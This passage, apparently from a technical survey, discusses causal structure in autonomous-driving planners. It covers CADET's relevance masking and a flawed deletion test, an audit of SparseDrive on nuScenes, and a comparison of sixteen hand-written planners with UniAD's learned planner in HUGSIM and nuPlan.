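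Their work also exposes a flaw in an obvious test of such repairs, which deletes physically irrelevant objects and checks whether the plan stays the same. If the repair has already hidden every object with low physical relevance, the deletion changes nothing the planner sees, so the planner gets a perfect score even if the relevance estimates are wrong. A mask of this kind scored exactly 1.00 on every planner they tried. They replaced the test with one that uses the known status of the synthetic objects and another that inserts new objects. The same problem arises when a researcher uses a causal graph both to choose a policy's inputs and to choose the shifts that test it.

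Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive on real nuScenes scenes. On average, a road user that could affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as one that could not. In some frames, however, an irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as a real cause did. SparseDrive has therefore learned much of the right causal structure from recordings, but does not apply it reliably.

Hiding the irrelevant road users changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that these scores do not show whether a policy relies on the causally relevant road users. Reliance on irrelevant ones may instead seldom affect driving. A closed-loop test could distinguish between these explanations by placing harmless objects beside the road and counting needless stops, with and without CADET.

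CADET's estimate of physical relevance is a simple causal graph, with an arrow from an object to the plan only if the object could get in the car's way. This excludes building facades, but also some objects that are good reasons to slow down. A stationary bus at a stop outside the car's path may have little physical relevance, although a careful driver would slow down in case a passenger walked out from behind it. If the planner had learned to do the same, the audit could treat this as a spurious correlation.

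### Hand-written rules on learned perception

Hand-written planners rely even more on prior knowledge. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compares sixteen of them with the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end system. Each hand-written planner combines a textbook method for finding a path with another for choosing how to drive along it.

The design meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. For the main test, Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner, so every planner received the same detected objects, forecasts and road areas. Look tuned the textbook planners on nuScenes, then used them unchanged in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that adds cars to reconstructions of real drives. However, the design compares rules with learning, rather than the same network with and without a graph.

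Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and seven scored lower. The best planner searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles and then optimises the car's movement along it. The table gives its scores out of 100 by difficulty, alongside those of two learned systems that other researchers tested on the same 436 scenarios.

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean |
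|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best textbook planner | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
| UniAD's planner | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 32.0 |
| DrivoR | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 35.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 |

The textbook planner did better than UniAD's planner where its rules contain the relevant causal knowledge. It treats a detected stationary car as an obstacle and plans a path round it, unless the car might be waiting in traffic. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 such scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner also did much better with oncoming cars, because it compares its own future positions with their forecast ones. It did no better against cars that steered at the ego vehicle. One likely reason is that it checks its plan against a fixed forecast, which is equivalent to a causal graph with no arrow from the ego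 vehicle's movement to the other driver's response.

The rules also limit how ego status can affect the plan. Measured speed can legitimately affect it because speed physically determines what the car can do next. But HUGSIM provides no speed limit, so the planners also derive their target speed from the current speed. This could keep a slow car slow, much as in the inertia problem, so Look added a minimum target speed. Even so, planners that used one of the four methods for choosing speed barely accelerated from the start and completed little of the route.

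All sixteen planners received the same information and were built on similar assumptions about what can affect the car, but their mean scores ranged from 26.2 to 41.8. This spread is larger than the 9.8-point gap between the best of them and UniAD's planner. How a planner turns causal knowledge into movement can therefore matter at least as much as the knowledge.

Results on nuPlan support the same conclusion. With exact object positions and a detailed map, Look's best planner scored 79.3 on a set of difficult scenarios with reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner scored 69.2 as a purely learned planner and 82.0 with rule-based refinement of its paths. On a more typical set, also with reactive traffic, Look's planner scored 90.4 and CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 90.6.
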